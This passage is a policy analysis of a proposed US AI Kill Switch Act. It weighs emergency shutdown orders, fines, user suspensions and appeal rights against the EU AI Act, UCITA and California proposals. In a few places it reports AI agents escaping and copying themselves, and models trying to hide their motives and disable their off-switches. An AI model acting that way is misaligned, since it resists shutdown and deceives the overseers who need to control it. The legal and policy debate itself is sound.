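3. The secretary has five days to answer, which means until the following Monday at the latest. If no answer comes, the law treats the silence as a refusal.
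4. Within 60 days of the order, the company may ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

Preserving the weights is sensible because it keeps the shutdown reversible. A company that panicked and erased its model would destroy the evidence and the means of restoring the service. The weights remain a target for thieves, so the company has to keep guarding them even while it can't sell the model.

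Treating silence as a refusal partly protects the company, since an agency can't delay a court case by never replying. But it also means a mistaken order can stand after reconsideration without any official writing down a reason. The secretary must report to Congress on each order, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and doesn't require anyone to publish it.

The 48-hour deadline is more troublesome. A company may need several days to find out why an agent misbehaved, so it might have to write its petition before it knew. By contrast, the bill gives a company 15 days to report an incident, so the government might not hear about an escaped agent for two weeks, when an emergency power would be of little use.

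Court review is also slow. The same court took more than six months to rule on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. A company can ask judges to pause an order while they consider it, but the bill sets no timetable for their decision.

A company that defies an order while waiting for the judges to rule could be fined up to $20 million a day. The maximum for other violations is $2 million a day. A company that only just meets the revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day, so even the smaller maximum fine would exceed its daily revenue. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and might be tempted to pay the larger fine for a week. CISA must hold a hearing before it imposes either fine, and must consider whether the company acted in good faith.

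The bill also asks CISA to consider requiring a graded response, in which companies could slow a model down, limit access to it, disable one of its capabilities, suspend it or shut it down. Companies might also have to move dependent operations to a backup or to an earlier version of the model. For a hospital, this would be far more useful than an explanation of why its software had stopped. Unfortunately, CISA only has to consider requiring these measures, and must weigh the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure. It could require only the basic abilities to stop a model and cut off its users.

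### Suspending individual users

One of those basic abilities has had little attention. Every company under the law would have to be able to suspend an account, a user or a "use pattern" that the company or the secretary identifies as posing a risk of a covered incident, a violation of any law, or a violation of the company's own terms of service.

This goes well beyond catastrophes. Terms of service forbid many legal activities, and a risk of a violation is enough, even if the user hasn't committed one. A security researcher's request that a model look for flaws in banking software resembles a thief's. If the secretary identified such requests as a risky use pattern, a suspension could stop everyone who uses the model to find flaws and fix them.

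The provision has a legitimate use. If a criminal is using an AI model to attack hospitals, suspending one account is much better than suspending the model. Companies already suspend accounts under their own rules, but the government may have intelligence that they lack.

The bill only requires the *ability* to suspend users whom the secretary names. The secretary could compel a suspension only through an emergency order, which requires a covered incident. But beyond the general rule of proportionality, the bill doesn't require the user to have any connection to the incident. And outside an emergency, a company that depends on CISA's goodwill might suspend a customer after an informal phone call. The bill wouldn't require the company to tell the customer that the government had asked, because the duty to notify users applies only to formal orders.

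Congress could let officials use this power only against users who pose a risk of a covered incident. For ordinary breaches of law, officials could go to a judge, as they normally must in California before interrupting phone service. A company doesn't need the government's help to enforce its own terms of service.

### No end date, and no appeal for users

An order under the bill has no expiry date. The bill also does not specify what a company must fix or prove to get its model back. This was one of Rozenshtein's complaints about the June suspension.

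A better rule would make the order itself expire after, say, seven days unless a judge extends it. The government would then have to keep showing that the danger was real, and an official embarrassed about a mistake could just let the order lapse. But a dangerous model might come back because a court was slow. A judge could deal with that by extending the order for a few days before hearing the full case.

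Only the company has the right to petition and to use the special route to the appeals court. A law firm or hospital that lost access might still sue under general administrative law, as Legion LegalTech did in June, but the government would probably argue that Congress intended only the company to bring a challenge. The company's interests can differ from its customers'. It may prefer to stay on good terms with CISA, or welcome an excuse to withdraw a troublesome product.

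The bill provides no compensation for a wrongful order. Full compensation could be enormous for a model with hundreds of millions of users, which might deter officials from acting in a real emergency. But a fixed payment to critical services, like India's hourly rate for wrongly locked phones, would cover some of the cost of switching to a backup.

The bill also doesn't describe how a company can verify that an order is genuine. If an attacker convincingly imitated the secretary, an engineer might feel pressure to comply because each day's delay could cost $20 million. CISA could require the company to call back on a number agreed in advance and speak to a second official.

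### What an older software law required

In the 1990s, American lawmakers argued at length about the remote disabling of business software. In October 1990, during a payment dispute with the cosmetics maker Revlon, the software company Logisticon dialled into Revlon's computers and disabled the programs that ran its warehouses. Revlon couldn't ship goods from those warehouses for about three days.

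The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), a model law that a national body of state law commissioners approved in 1999, tried to set limits. Its section 816 dealt with "electronic self-help", meaning that a supplier disables a customer's software remotely after a breach of contract instead of going to court. The original text banned this for mass-market software. For other software, the supplier had to meet several conditions:

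- The customer had separately agreed to a term that allowed it.
- The supplier gave 15 days' notice to a person the customer had chosen. The notice had to describe the alleged breach and name someone at the supplier who could discuss it.
- The supplier had no reason to know that disabling the software would seriously harm public health or safety, or gravely harm the public interest in a way that affected outsiders.

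A customer could ask a court to stop the supplier, and the court had to consider the request promptly. After a wrongful shutdown, the customer could recover damages, sometimes even for lost business that the contract had excluded.

These rules protect users in ways that the AI Kill Switch Act doesn't. The notice names a person to call, users have time to go to court before the software stops, and the rules cover hospital patients even though they never signed the contract. Customers still disliked the section, and in 2002 the commissioners changed it to ban electronic self-help altogether. By then most states had lost interest in UCITA. Only Virginia and Maryland adopted it, and several states passed laws to protect their residents from it.

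Section 816 would also be a poor fit for an AI emergency, because 15 days' notice is too long when an escaped agent is copying itself. It suits commercial disputes, such as Anthropic's decision to cut off Windsurf with less than five days' notice. Even in those disputes, though, it would not have covered a hosted AI model, because its limits applied to software that the customer held. A hosted model would have come under another section of UCITA, which let the supplier of an online service end access after a serious breach without the 15 days' notice.

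### Brussels and Sacramento

The European Union already has a shutdown power for AI models. Since August 2026, Article 93 of its AI Act has let the European Commission request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A company that ignores the request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can first open a "structured dialogue" with the company and make any promises it offers legally binding. It must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before it acts. In urgent cases, the Commission may act at once but must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review its decision. This rule is better than the American bill's, which allows up to five days of silence.

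The European trigger is worse because, read literally, it sets the lowest bar for the most drastic measure. The Commission may demand that a company reduce a model's risks only when an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. To demand a recall, it needs only to find the measure "necessary and appropriate". The general principle of proportionality in EU law should prevent the Commission from exploiting this, but clearer wording would have been safer.

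A European withdrawal would probably have a smaller reach than the June order, since a company can usually tell which country its customers connect from.

| | US export letter, June 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act | EU AI Act, Article 93 | UCITA section 816, original text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary, after consulting two other officials | European Commission | The software supplier |
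| Trigger | None stated | A covered incident has occurred | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | The customer breaks the contract |
| Notice | None | To users, as soon as practicable after the order | Normally ten working days or more for the company to respond | 15 days for the customer |
| Time limit | None | None | None | None |
| Appeal | Licence application or lawsuit | Petition, then appeals court; company only | EU courts; hard for users to bring a case | Customer can ask a court to block it |
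| Compensation | None | None | Only by suing the EU and proving a serious breach of law | Damages for wrongful use |

In 2024, before Congress considered the idea, California's legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), which would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training a large model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting in part that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. The AI Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold is open to the same objection.

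Newsom returned to the idea in an executive order on September 18, 2026, after a summer of incidents with rogue agents (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order asked experts to consider an off-switch but didn't require one (CBS News, 2026, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). The four advisers included Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Rob Reich of Stanford.

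California published its recommendations on November 18. Officials could order an immediate shutdown if a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). This gives the first chance to act to the company, which knows its own systems. The recommendations would also make developers report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and demonstrate that they can shut their models down. Lieu's bill requires companies to maintain that ability but not to practise using it. CISA would check only after it had given an order, so a faulty switch might not be discovered until it was needed.

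California might also assign independent auditors to companies, which now choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told state senators that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. An auditor the company can't dismiss would be a useful witness in a dispute over whether a model was dangerous enough to stop.

All this needs legislation, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on "real shutdown authority" when he takes office in January. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI praised the report's detailed guidance on emergency shutdowns, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

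### Rival bills, and one switch holder or fifty

Feldgoise and colleagues list a bill by Representative Tom Kean, a New Jersey Republican, and Senate bill 5417 alongside Lieu's and California's plans as proposals to require AI "kill switches". Only some of these proposals would also let officials order their use. A law can require companies to be able to stop their own models without letting the government order them to do it, and that requirement is much easier to defend than the power to give the order.

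The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, is broader. It would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and developers would be liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. On-site evaluators could detect an incident sooner than regulators would learn of it from a report 15 days later. The liability rule would help people harmed by an AI system, but not customers who lose a model because of a mistaken order. Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months.

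Lawmakers also have to decide whether states may set stricter rules than the federal government. The FRONTIER Act, another federal bill on advanced AI, would originally have barred states from adding certain obligations for AI developers. Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, now wants to keep stricter state laws. Lieu would also reject a federal limit on how strict state rules can be. Newsom wants Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026).

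A minimum standard that states can exceed makes sense for safety tests, because a company that passes the strictest test will usually pass the rest. But each additional government with shutdown powers adds to the risk of a wrongful order. If ten governments can each stop a model worldwide, and each has a 2% chance per year of giving a wrongful order, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Having more governments with this power also makes it more likely that someone will act in a real emergency. A reasonable division would let states set stricter standards and order a stop for users within their borders, and leave orders with a wider reach to the federal government.

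### Is a mandated switch worth having?

Supporters of AI off-switches argue that people should always be able to stop a machine they have built. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns against developing superintelligent AI, said the government must be able to shut down AI systems "when they threaten national security". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI pointed out that no law guarantees that companies can stop their own models. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network made a commercial argument, saying that "brakes are the reason cars go fast" and that customers will trust agents that somebody can stop.

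The sponsors also cite a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring such a capability. The poll came from the AI Policy Institute, which favours stricter AI rules. The result is believable, but public support for an off-switch doesn't settle who should be allowed to use it.

For an ordinary hosted model, the mandate would add little, since the supplier can already refuse requests. It would matter more for agents, whose activity may be spread over many computers and accounts, and for companies that have never checked how long a full shutdown takes. A switch is also most likely to fail in these cases. Semafor notes that models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable their off-switches. The bill treats such behaviour as an incident, which allows the government to order a shutdown, but an order can't restore a company's control over an agent.

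The opposite worry is that the switch would work, but for the wrong people. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, opens with a rogue AI that disables air traffic control and changes the passwords on its own servers, then dismisses the scenario as science fiction. A switch would most plausibly cause a disaster if an attacker took it over, as happened with Stryker's device management system. If air traffic control depended on an AI model, an attacker who took over the model's off-switch could shut down both.

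That danger is real, but its size depends on the design. Lieu's bill would not let CISA shut down a model directly. The company would receive an order, and its staff would carry it out using controls that mostly exist already. The bill would create fewer new targets than an off-switch in every chip, but it would do little to protect existing ones. CISA would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting down models, which could recommend multi-party approval and limits on shutdown speed. Congress could make some of those standards compulsory for controls that can stop a service used by millions.

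The bill clears up part of the uncertainty that Frazier and Klaassen complained about. It is clear about who gives the order. It allows officials to shut off anything from one account to a whole model, with proportionality as the only guide. Its test for when an order is justified is too broad on unintended goals and too narrow on dangers that officials can foresee. The bill is still much clearer than the June letter.

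Dario Amodei also accepts that the government should be able to block models, but only with independent testing and protection against political favouritism. Lieu's bill provides neither, because the secretary would rely on the government's own assessment and could act against one company while ignoring the same fault in a competitor's model.

An emergency may not leave time for testing first, so the secretary might order a pause of a few days on the available evidence while an independent laboratory ran the same tests on the suspended model and its nearest rivals. If the rivals did just as badly, the secretary would have to restrict them too, lift the order, or explain publicly why one company deserved different treatment. In June, Anthropic had to run that comparison itself.
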